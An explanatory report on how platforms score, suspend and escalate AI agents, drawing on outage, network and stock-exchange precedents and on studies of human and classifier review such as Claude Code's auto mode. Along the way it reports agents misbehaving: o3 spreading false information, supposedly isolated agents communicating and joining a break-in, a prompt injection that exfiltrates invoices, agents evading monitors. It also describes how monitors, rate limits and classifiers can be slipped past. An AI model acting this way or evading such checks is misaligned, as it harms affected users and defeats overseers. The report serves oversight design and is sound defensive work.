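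In a network of 990 sound agents and ten bad ones, buyers would eventually shut out about 52 sound agents and four bad ones. All 56 would have more failures than successes on record, and none could get another order to improve its record. An auditor would find that the scores matched the records.

When each buyer keeps its own local score, a sound agent that fails its first order for one buyer can still prove itself to others. If five buyers judged it independently by the same rule, the chance that all five would shut it out would be less than one in a million. Sharing reports between buyers reduces this protection.

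Scores that fall while an agent is idle make the loop worse. Under the specification for Microsoft's toolkit, other agents would by default refuse to deal with an agent wrongly marked down to 650. If that agent found no work, its score would keep falling, and it would lose its credentials in just over a week.

Trial orders can break the loop. If buyers give a sound agent ten trial orders after it fails its first order, the chance that it still scores below 0.5 is less than one in 10,000. But about 85% of bad agents in the same position would also get back above 0.5, so buyers should demand a higher score as evidence builds. Trial orders should also be small enough that a buyer can afford to lose some.

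### Releasing changes slowly

A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traced both outages to changes that had reached the whole network within seconds. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most such changes in stages, monitors their effects and automatically reverses those that cause problems.

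An agent platform could test a new scoring formula on some of its agents before using it on the rest. Suppose a faulty formula raises the share of harmless agents flagged from 1% to 5%. In a trial on 1,000 agents, the operator would see about 51 flags instead of 11, far too large a jump to be chance. Stopping the rollout there would prevent nearly 4,000 more harmless agents from being flagged elsewhere on the platform. The operator could also run the new formula without acting on its results, as Microsoft Entra's report-only mode does.

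Cloudflare releases many changes first to customers who pay nothing. If a platform copied this, its mistakes might first affect its smallest sellers, which can least afford to lose a week's orders, so starting with a random sample would be fairer.

Staged release works best against faults that show up quickly. A formula that slightly underrates new sellers might pass every stage because it causes no sudden jump in flags. Staging also delays changes, which helps attackers, so an operator still needs to be able to lower a single dangerous agent's score immediately. The operator rarely has such an urgent reason to change the formula for everyone at once.

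### When a score is missing or wrong

Cloudflare's software now rejects a file it can't read and keeps using the last good one. The platform could likewise keep using each agent's last good score. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 agents turn harmful over a year, at a steady rate. The chance that any of them turns harmful during a three-hour outage is about 3%, so old scores would be nearly as good as new ones. This would not hold if an attacker caused the outage or waited for one.

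Hood's draft is stricter because it forbids buyers from relying on a score older than their own limit. Buyers that adopted his 30-second limit for purchases would run out of usable scores within a minute of a scorer going offline. They could avoid this by setting a longer limit in advance for small purchases during an outage.

Old scores also help only if the software detects that the new ones are bad. A check for valid numbers would accept a score of zero for every agent, so the software should also check the scores as a group and reject an update if the share of agents below the threshold jumps from 1% to 100%.

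If no usable score exists, the system must either let the agent proceed or block it. Cloudflare now lets traffic through if its bot-scoring system has no usable file, because an unfiltered website is better than one that is down. Access, its service for controlling who can log in to a company's applications, did the opposite when it failed in November. New users couldn't log in, but nobody got past the check.

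The cost formula for overrides can guide this choice. If one agent in 1,000 is harmful, blocking an agent with no score is worthwhile only if the harm it might do is more than 999 times the cost of wrongly blocking it. For a glove order that would cost $100 to delay, that limit is $99,900, so the buyer should let the order through. The harm from a request for thousands of patient records could easily exceed that limit. If attackers took advantage of outages and one agent in 100 were harmful, the limit would drop to $9,900. A buyer can also allow small orders and hold large ones.

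### Letting buyers disregard a score

A buyer with its own evidence may have good reason to ignore a central flag. In the example with 1,094 flags, a flagged agent has an 8.7% chance of being harmful. Suppose harmful agents fill 70% of their orders and sound ones fill 95%. If the hospital group has received 20 full orders in a row from the agent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if the scorer flagged the agent because somebody hijacked it this morning, those past orders are no evidence that it is still sound. Buyers need to know the reason for a flag before they overrule it, and they should be free to overrule it only when any losses would be their own.

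This freedom has to remain available when the scorer fails. Cloudflare's login page depended on another Cloudflare service that also failed during the November outage, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't log in to change their settings, including any rule that was blocking their visitors.

Improvised workarounds are also risky. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations affected by the outage, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary fixes had become permanent. A buyer could avoid much of this risk by deciding beforehand who may disregard a score, for which purchases and for how long.

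### Correcting a mistake once for everyone

Supporters of central scoring reply that a mistake in one place is easier to find and fix than the same mistake in 50 places. In February 2026, a wrong entry from an outside source caused the security company SentinelOne to raise alarms about a harmless file. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) reports that the company corrected its global list and sent all its customers an instruction to accept the file. If each customer had kept its own list, each would have had to find the mistake itself.

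A central record also lets a platform redo past decisions. On 28 April 2026, a fault at the email security company Abnormal AI affected its scoring for nearly eight hours and may have led it to flag legitimate messages. According to the company's *Email Detection Service Degradation* (2026), it planned to reprocess every message from that period after fixing the fault. An agent platform that kept its original trust signals could recalculate scores in the same way, but it could not restore the orders a seller had lost because of a wrong score, which raises questions of appeal and compensation.

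The reply is most convincing for faults that are easy to notice. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the November problem within three minutes of the first errors. But if a wrong score makes 999 harmless agents lose their customers, no error pages appear, and the agents get no orders that could show the score is wrong.

A central scorer can look for such mistakes by letting a random sample of flagged agents keep working under close watch and tight spending limits. If it sampled 100 of the 1,094 flagged agents, about 91 would turn out to be harmless. The operator would learn that most of its flags were wrong, but about nine harmful agents would run a little longer.

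## How suspension works and how far it should reach

Many flagged agents are harmless, so an operator needs measures milder than stopping an agent completely. The table lists measures in one workable order, from mild to severe.

| Step | Typical trigger | What enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower rate | A burst of activity or an unexplained alert | The gateway that carries the agent's requests | Activity returns to normal |
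| Read-only access | A failed safety check | The systems that hold the data | A clean record over a set number of actions |
| Quarantine | Repeated errors or refused requests | The gateway, or each caller separately | A timer |
| Suspension | Strong evidence of harm, or several quarantines in a row | The identity register, which stops vouching for the agent | A person's decision after a review |
| Revocation | A confirmed takeover or a serious breach | The identity register and every relying party | Nothing; the owner has to register a new agent |

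Slowing an agent down is often enough to gain time. If the operator cuts the wholesaler's agent from 50 orders a day to five, the agent can mishandle at most five a day while staff look into the complaints. Read-only access suits an agent that analyses records, but for a sales agent it amounts to a suspension.

These steps have no effect unless something refuses the agent's requests. Microsoft's tutorial includes sample code that connects its monitor to the trust score. The code records each tool call and then checks whether the agent is in quarantine. If so, it logs a policy violation but doesn't refuse the next call, so a developer who copied only this code would not have an enforced quarantine. The violations would also lower the agent's score. If each one counts as a zero for policy compliance, an agent with a score of 500 that makes 20 calls during its quarantine would fall to about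 390.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that revocation include freezing the agent's deposit and marking its past transactions for investigation, as well as cancelling its credentials. But a ban covers only the platform of the operator that imposes it, as Reid and colleagues point out about AI Village, the experiment in which agents searched for an invented contact list. Its operator eventually banned OpenAI's o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

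### Why agents are hard to stop

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of a task. If the operator stops only the parent, the sub-agents may carry on with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent, when stopped, also stop the sub-agents it started. They also recommend shutting agents down automatically after a time limit and capping the number of sub-agents that can run at once.

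The time limit is a backup for lost messages. Suppose an agent has ten sub-agents, each with ten of its own, and each shutdown message has a 2% chance of failing. On average, about four of the 110 sub-agents would miss the signal, but a 30-minute limit would still stop them all. A short limit would also interrupt legitimate work, so long tasks need renewals. A sub-agent should receive these only while its parent is still authorised.

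A shutdown is harder to pass on when the chain crosses company boundaries. The wholesaler's agent delegates deliveries to the haulier's booking agent, which also works for other customers. Stopping the booking agent would strand those customers' goods, so the shutdown should cancel the wholesaler's bookings and leave the booking agent running. Doing this requires a record of which agent is doing what for whom. Tomašev and colleagues want marketplaces to track every process that an agent has started or delegated.

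An agent may also act on permission it no longer has. In Reid and colleagues' example, the company's access system recorded that the purchase limit had been lowered from $20,000 to $10,000, but nothing interrupted the agent during several days of negotiation. After the agent closed the deal, the company's only practical remedy was the marketplace's dispute process.

Reid and colleagues propose that agents check their authority before every action that needs special permission, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff, and that the buyer's agent ask for confirmation before it commits to the final deal. The same checks make suspension work, because suspending an agent in effect lowers its limit to zero. An agent that checks only at the start of a task would miss a later suspension, as it would any other reduction in its limit.

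Other companies' information about a suspended agent can also be out of date. In Microsoft's toolkit, a buyer's agent can reuse a successful trust check for 15 minutes. In that time, an agent that stays just under the monitor's limit of 100 calls a minute could make almost 1,500 calls. The register could shorten this delay by notifying everyone who had recently checked the agent. Buyers would still need a fresh check before any large order, in case the notice failed to arrive.

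An operator that suspends an agent must decide separately what to do with its unfinished transactions. Suppose the operator suspends the wholesaler's agent while 40 orders are in progress, 25 of them already paid for. Freezing all 40 would leave 25 buyers without their money or their gloves. The operator could instead block new orders and have the wholesaler's staff complete or refund the existing ones. If somebody has hijacked the agent, some of those orders may be fake, so staff should confirm each one with the buyer first.

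Some customers can't wait for that, so the operator needs to know in advance who depends on an agent and how long they can manage without it.

### How service networks drop a failing server

Engineers who run large online services have long dealt with a similar problem. They run copies of the same program on many servers so that others can take over when one fails. Envoy, an open-source program that passes requests between services, stops sending requests to a server that keeps failing. Each copy of Envoy bases this decision on the results of its own requests, much as each buyer judges sellers by its own dealings with them under local scoring.

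According to Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)*, Envoy ejects a server after five errors in a row under the default settings. The ejection lasts 30 seconds the first time, 60 seconds the second, and so on up to a maximum of five minutes. Envoy can also send test requests to the server, and by default a successful test ends the ejection early.

A server that never recovered would be ejected ten times in about half an hour and cause about 50 errors for each caller, or about 2,500 errors across 50 callers. A caller can usually retry a failed web request with little harm, but 2,500 failed hospital orders would do serious harm. Buyers who copied this design would need to share warnings or limit the size of their orders after an ejection.

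Waiting for five errors in a row protects reliable servers but is slow to catch those that fail only some of the time. A seller that fills 95% of its orders would handle more than three million, on average, before failing five in a row. The wholesaler's agent, which fails half of its large orders, would handle an average of 62 of them. Envoy can therefore also compare servers' success rates, and by default it looks for those more than 1.9 standard deviations below the average.

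This comparison works well when one server is much worse than the rest. But if more than about 22% of the servers fail equally badly, they lower the average and widen the spread so much that none of them stands out. A platform that compared sellers this way could miss a fault that many of them shared.

Envoy also limits how many servers it ejects, by default to 10% of a group, because the remaining servers have to handle all the requests. Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes another safeguard. When fewer than half of the servers are available, Envoy ignores their health and sends requests either to all of them or to none, depending on the settings. Sending to all makes sense if some requests are likely to succeed, while sending to none gives overloaded servers a chance to recover.

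For glove orders, "all" might be better, since a poor supplier may still deliver something. For requests to see patient records, the choice should be "none". Automatic return also suits accidental faults better than fraud, because a dishonest agent can wait 30 seconds and start again.

### What stock exchanges learned in 2015

Stock exchanges use central halts instead. On 6 May 2010, the prices of many US shares suddenly collapsed and then recovered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes how the exchanges responded. They first introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved sharply. In April 2013, they began to replace these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. If the price would move beyond the bands, trading in that share pauses. Separate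 rules halt the whole market when a broad index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

The single-share pauses faced a severe test on 24 August 2015. Citing SEC research, InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose units trade like shares, so trading in each affected product stopped about three times on average.

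A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, but nearly half of those shares hadn't started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders struggled to value the funds, and the funds' prices fell rapidly. The safeguards that delayed the shares therefore contributed to halts in the funds. They can't explain everything, because a large fund that tracks companies listed on Nasdaq also swung sharply, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time.

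The way trading restarted may have made matters worse. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that exchanges had no common rules for reopening after a halt. If a share's main exchange hadn't reopened after ten minutes, the other exchanges could resume trading without it.

In January 2017, regulators approved a change that makes a trading pause last until the main exchange reopens, normally through an auction that collects orders and finds a single price (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, Federal Register, 2017). Other exchanges can restart without the main exchange only if it reports a technical fault. The price bands are then three times their normal width for the first 30 seconds. They are based on the last band before the pause, which should be closer to recent trading and so make another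 halt less likely.

The main exchanges also aligned their auctions. If an auction needs more time, they extend it and gradually allow a wider range of prices. These changes took effect in November 2017. In 2019, the SEC made the whole system permanent and removed another cause of needless halts, the narrowing of the price bands 15 minutes into the day. Until then, the bands had been twice as wide for those first 15 minutes, and more than 21% of all pauses and near-pauses came in the five minutes after they narrowed.

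The exchanges reported that the new system worked well during volatile trading in February 2018. But nothing like August 2015 had happened again by the time the SEC approved the system, so its reopening rules hadn't been tested under the conditions that prompted them.

### When a halt spreads the trouble

A halt contains trouble when the agent is causing the harm and others can manage without it. For example, cutting off an agent that sends malicious instructions protects every agent it hasn't yet reached. But a halt can spread trouble when others need the agent's work or information, as the funds needed share prices, or when its competitors can't take on its customers.

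Suppose ten wholesalers each receive 1,000 glove orders a day and can fill up to 1,200. If the operator halts some of them, buyers divide their orders equally among the rest.

| Wholesalers halted | Daily orders for each of the others | Share they can fill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,111 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 96% |
| 3 | 1,429 | 84% |
| 4 | 1,667 | 72% |

Halting one of the ten wholesalers causes no shortage, but after three are halted, the other seven can fill only 84% of their orders. If the operator suspends any wholesaler that fills less than 85%, it will then suspend all seven, although none of them has changed how it works.

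A 10% cap, like Envoy's, would allow only one automatic halt here, which would prevent this chain reaction. But if an attacker had taken over four of the wholesalers' agents, the cap would leave three of them running. The operator should apply the cap to automatic halts for poor performance and let an authorised person exceed it after a security breach.

The backlog that builds up during a suspension can lead to another one. Suppose a wholesaler normally receives 50 orders a day and can fill 60. If buyers hold their orders until a two-day suspension ends, the wholesaler returns to a backlog of 100. It can fill only ten extra orders a day, so it needs ten days to catch up. The late deliveries could lower its score and get it suspended again, much like the repeated halts of 2015.

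The operator can avoid this by readmitting buyers gradually and allowing for the backlog when it scores deliveries. Envoy has a similar optional setting, which adds a random delay to each ejection so that callers don't all return to a recovering server at once.

### Harm that shows only across many agents

Some harm can't be seen in any one agent's record. Suppose five sellers' pricing agents each raise their prices on about one day in ten, so each record looks ordinary. If the agents acted independently, all five would raise prices on the same day only about once in 100,000 days. If they did so three times in a month, something would have to connect them. The cause might still be innocent, such as a price increase by the sellers' shared manufacturer, so the operator would need to check costs before intervening.

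Reid and colleagues explain how pricing agents can reach high prices without communicating. Each agent observes that its rivals often follow a price increase but match any cut, so cutting prices gains nothing. No single buyer can see enough prices to prove that this is happening, so someone has to watch the whole market for prices that move together.

Monitors can also look for signs of coordination in the agents' written reasoning. But Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor detects, since that could encourage them to coordinate in ways the monitor would miss.

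Agents can do collective damage even when each one works properly. For example, thousands of shopping agents may all switch to one seller at once after a small price cut. That seller then raises its price, and they all move to the next. Suspending one agent would achieve almost nothing. A delay between each agent's decision and its order would slow the cycle and give sellers time to respond.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suspending only one of the agents in the break-in would have left hundreds of others running.

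### DeepMind's circuit breakers for agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for whole markets of agents. They worry that a network of limited agents could together match the full range of human abilities before anyone noticed. The breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in new tools.

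The market could first raise the cost of transactions or limit the rate of requests for particular agents or parts of the market. It would pause all non-essential activity only in a severe case. The paper adds three levels of control for the risk that the network's abilities grow too fast.

| Level | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Always | Agents that run code can reach agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway |
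| Dynamic | When a measure crosses a threshold | The market quarantines an agent that is creating new agents unusually fast |
| Emergency | When growth in ability has to stop quickly | The market disables the tools that agents use to modify themselves |

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers hidden and change them over time. Reid and colleagues would also hide them, whereas stock exchanges publish their price bands. Under a published limit of 100 calls a minute per agent, ten agents could each make 99, or 990 in total. If the operator secretly chose a new limit between 60 and 100 each day, an agent would have to stay below 60 to be safe. But honest agents would sometimes exceed a limit they couldn't know.

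A market-wide pause also requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as essential. In the purchasing network, orders for operating theatres might continue while orders for routine cleaning supplies wait. The platform would have to keep the list of essential orders itself, because an agent could call any order essential to avoid the pause.

Attackers might deliberately trip a breaker with a flood of tiny transactions, which could stop everyone else from trading. Tomašev and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a very small tax on interactions between agents. At one cent each, a million messages would cost an attacker $10,000, while an honest agent that exchanged 200 messages over an order would pay $2. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who captured the central controls could disable them or turn them against others.

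The paper reports no tests of these proposals and describes many of them as undeveloped. Its rule for restarting is similar to the one the stock exchanges adopted, in that a full halt doesn't end just because time has passed. The system sends the case for analysis and resumes full operation only after someone or something has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The length of the halt would then depend on how fast the reviewers work. On a platform that handles 10,000 orders a day, a six-hour review would delay about 2,500.

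## Can people handle the cases escalated to them?

A person reviewing a suspended agent may know things that the scores leave out, such as what the agent's owner meant by an instruction. But reviewers get tired, and a network of agents can produce cases faster than they can read them.

### When to call a person

*SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents, includes an example from procurement. When an agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, the software holds the order and sends it to the procurement managers for review. They can approve, reject or change it, and the software rechecks a changed order before sending it. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the software rejects the order.

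High stakes are only one reason to escalate. The table shows how the purchasing network might route different kinds of case.

| Trigger | Example | Who should get the case | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | An unusually large order | The buyer's procurement manager | Refuse the order |
| Irreversible action | An agent tries to send patient records to another company | The person responsible for the records | Refuse the request |
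| Low confidence | Disputes jump, but the cause is unclear | The operator's reviewers, with help from the seller's staff | Allow small orders only |
| Disagreement between scorers | The hospital group scores a seller at 0.5 and the care homes at 0.98 | The operator's reviewers, who can look for the cause | Each buyer keeps its own score |
| Repeated blocks | The system refuses three of an agent's requests in a row | The agent's owner | Stop the agent |

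SARC refuses unanswered cases because letting them through would remove the check whenever reviewers were overloaded. An attacker could then send hundreds of trivial requests to get a harmful one through without review. But refusing could also leave the care homes without gloves because a manager was at lunch and missed the request, so essential orders need a backup reviewer.

Triggers also need exact definitions, because reviewers may disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones, but they would have much less to disagree about with a rule such as "€50,000 or more".

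### What the reviewer needs to see

A request can look harmless to a reviewer who sees only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

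The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In the table, the second and third screens each added something to the one before, and the fourth presented the same facts as the third more clearly.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
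| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see unsafe requests might do worse.

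A reviewer would learn even less from a trust score alone than from the short description. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a reviewer who sees only a risk score must either redo the investigation or accept the software's assessment. For the wholesaler's agent, the reviewer would need the disputed orders, the hospital group's delivery counts and the date the failures began.

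### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before it ran most commands. Its auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Riskier actions, such as running commands or starting sub-agents, go to a language model that classifies them. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

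The system also checks that the user would have wanted a task before a parent agent hands it to a sub-agent, because the parent's instruction will look to the sub-agent like a request from the user. When the sub-agent finishes, the system reviews everything it did, in case a malicious web page or file hijacked it. If the system finds a problem in this review, it only warns the parent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

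In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions, nearly all harmless, from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher, because the 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed.

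The limit of three blocks would therefore catch many persistent agents but not all. If an agent tried three harmful actions in a row, and the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through about 43% of the time.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of changes to critical systems.

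### How people compare with the automated check

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of how carefully 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission requests in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

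Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers might have paid more attention on a real project, where they had code of their own to lose. But only a very large improvement would close a gap of 75 percentage points.

The results also suggest that a tired person adds little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

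People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who were asked to approve or reject every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach. They had far fewer requests to read than many programmers do, and each was in plain language. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

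A second group in Yan's experiment saw only ten requests, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group stopped 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer requests brought no visible benefit. The full set of eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or tell the agent to ask. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Overall, they stopped only about 40% of overreaching actions, but felt no less in control than the other groups. A rule to ask first is therefore a weak safeguard against something the agent should never do, and a firm ban would work better.

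### Which decisions to send to people

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. This suggests that people engage more with plans. Users judge a plan by whether it matches what they want, which they know best, and they have to review plans far less often than commands.

Rejection rates don't show how well people detect danger. Most individual commands are safe, so a low rejection rate may be appropriate. A user may also reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. The rate also varies between tools. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans, and notes that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plans.

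The hospital group could apply this by asking its procurement manager whether to move half its glove orders to a new supplier for three months. Software could then check each order against the agreed prices and quantities. The manager would use their knowledge of the hospital's needs to make one decision instead of reviewing dozens of nearly identical requests.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. The auditor in the earlier example was supposed to receive only totals, and a user could have approved that plan. Software therefore has to compare each action with the plan and escalate any important departure, such as a new recipient or a higher price.

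### How many reviewers a platform needs

Suppose a platform has 2,000 agents, and each takes 200 actions a day that need an automated check. If the check flags 0.4% of these 400,000 actions, people must review 1,600 cases a day. At three minutes per case, that takes 80 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day would handle 120 cases, so the platform would need 14 reviewers every day, mostly to look at harmless actions.

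Small changes in the check can greatly change how much people have to review. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier, used alone, blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the platform would escalate 34,000 cases a day, which would take 1,700 hours to review. Claude Code also reduces the load by letting a blocked agent try another approach before the case goes to a person. If agents resolved nine in ten blocks this way, the 80 hours of review would fall to eight.

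Reviewers could also work faster, but they would probably miss more. At 33 seconds per case, the time people took with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, 1,600 cases would need only about 15 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the platform has 40 hours for 80 hours of work, either half the cases get no review or each gets 90 seconds instead of three minutes.

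Even with enough hours in total, cases can pile up when several arrive at once. SARC estimates the average wait with a standard formula:

average wait = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*).

Here *c* is the number of reviewers on duty, *μ* the number of cases each can handle in an hour, *λ* the number of cases that arrive in an hour, and *P* the chance that a new case has to wait. The table shows the formula's results for reviewers who work around the clock and average three minutes a case.

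| Cases a day | Average wait with four reviewers on duty | Average wait with five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 1,840 | 16 minutes | 76 seconds |
| 1,920 | Grows without limit | 100 seconds |

With four reviewers, a 15% increase in cases makes the average wait more than five times as long. Many orders would then wait longer than SARC's ten-minute limit, and the software would refuse them before anyone reviewed them. A fifth reviewer prevents this, but the platform then pays for 120 reviewer hours a day for 80 hours of work.

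### Why attention fades

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its human operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between relying on automation too much and ignoring it, for example after too many false alarms. A reviewer can make either mistake, by approving whatever an agent proposes or by dismissing every warning about it.

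*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents. It describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

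Turan's simulation shows how fatigue could make extra review harmful. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only the riskiest 64% of actions. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. Anthropic's testers also got worse as requests accumulated, but most missed the dangerous command even early on.

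### Keeping reviewers effective

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. Anthropic's study suggests that 50 cases in a row may be too many, although its testers were reading quick permission requests while doing something else. At three minutes a case, a reviewer would reach 50 after two and a half hours. The platform could move people to other work before then and check whether their accuracy drops.

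Reviewers may not notice when their attention slips, so measuring their accuracy requires planted errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people and found that their oversight often lapsed without their realising. The platform could add fake harmful requests to the queue and have the software refuse them whatever the reviewer decides. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90% of the fakes and an inattentive one catches 50%. If the platform investigates anyone who catches fewer than 15 out of 20, it will pick out about 98% of inattentive reviewers and 1% of attentive ones. If one case in 50 is fake, a reviewer who handles 120 cases a day will see 20 fakes in just over eight days.

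Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, so Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying real near misses. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with breaks, a change of task or training.

When the queue grows despite these measures, Reid and colleagues would slow down the agents or pause those with the lowest priority. In the example with four reviewers, pausing agents that produce 13% of the cases would cut the average wait from 16 minutes to 3. The operator should start with the agents filling the queue. Otherwise an attacker could slow down competitors by flooding the queue.

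Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent. If they can only refuse single requests, the wholesaler's agent can confirm another order it can't fill a minute after a refusal. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause a whole workflow, withdraw an agent's access and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. Many organisations don't know how fast they could do this, but could find out by running regular drills. In a 2026 poll described in ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

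### Local owners or a central team

The people who run an agent usually know best what it should be doing. In most of the cases the classifier missed, the right decision depended on whether the user had agreed to an action. The user could easily answer that, but a central reviewer would have to guess, much as the classifier did.

Local review also spreads the work. If 200 teams each own ten of the platform's 2,000 agents, each team averages eight of the 1,600 daily cases, which take 24 minutes to review. That is far below the load at which Anthropic's testers did worst. Each team can also choose what to review by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every action that affects live systems, and a manager at Garner Health who has the agent ask before it messages other people.

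But an owner may be asleep when a case arrives, or may gain from approving it. The wholesaler's sales manager has little reason to stop an agent that is hitting its sales target. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval.

A central team can also more easily connect cases that look minor on their own, such as one slightly odd request at each of 30 companies.

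A platform can send each case to the owner first and give the central team a summary. The central team would take over if the owner didn't answer in time, if similar cases appeared at several companies, or if the owner stood to gain at someone else's expense. It could pause an agent but not approve a purchase for the buyer, following the rule that a central body may block agents but not vouch for them. In the case of the half-filled orders, the central team could pause large orders and ask the wholesaler's staff to check their stock feed, while the care homes kept buying gloves.

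## Who answers for a wrong score?

When an agent loses work because of a wrong score, the scorer can say that it only supplied information, and the relying party can say that it followed the score, as everyone else did. The agent's owner bears the loss but often can't see the evidence, so it can't show who made the mistake.

Suppose the operator of the purchasing network scores each carrier on its latest 20 jobs and attaches a warning to any score below an unpublished threshold of 0.80. The haulier has delivered everything it collected, but on four jobs the wholesaler had only half filled the orders, and the hospital group's software reported all four as incomplete deliveries. With 16 good jobs out of 20, the haulier's booking agent scores 17/22, or 0.77. The haulier's 50 customers have set their own agents to refuse any carrier with a warning, so the booking agent gets no new work, although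 nobody has ordered a suspension.

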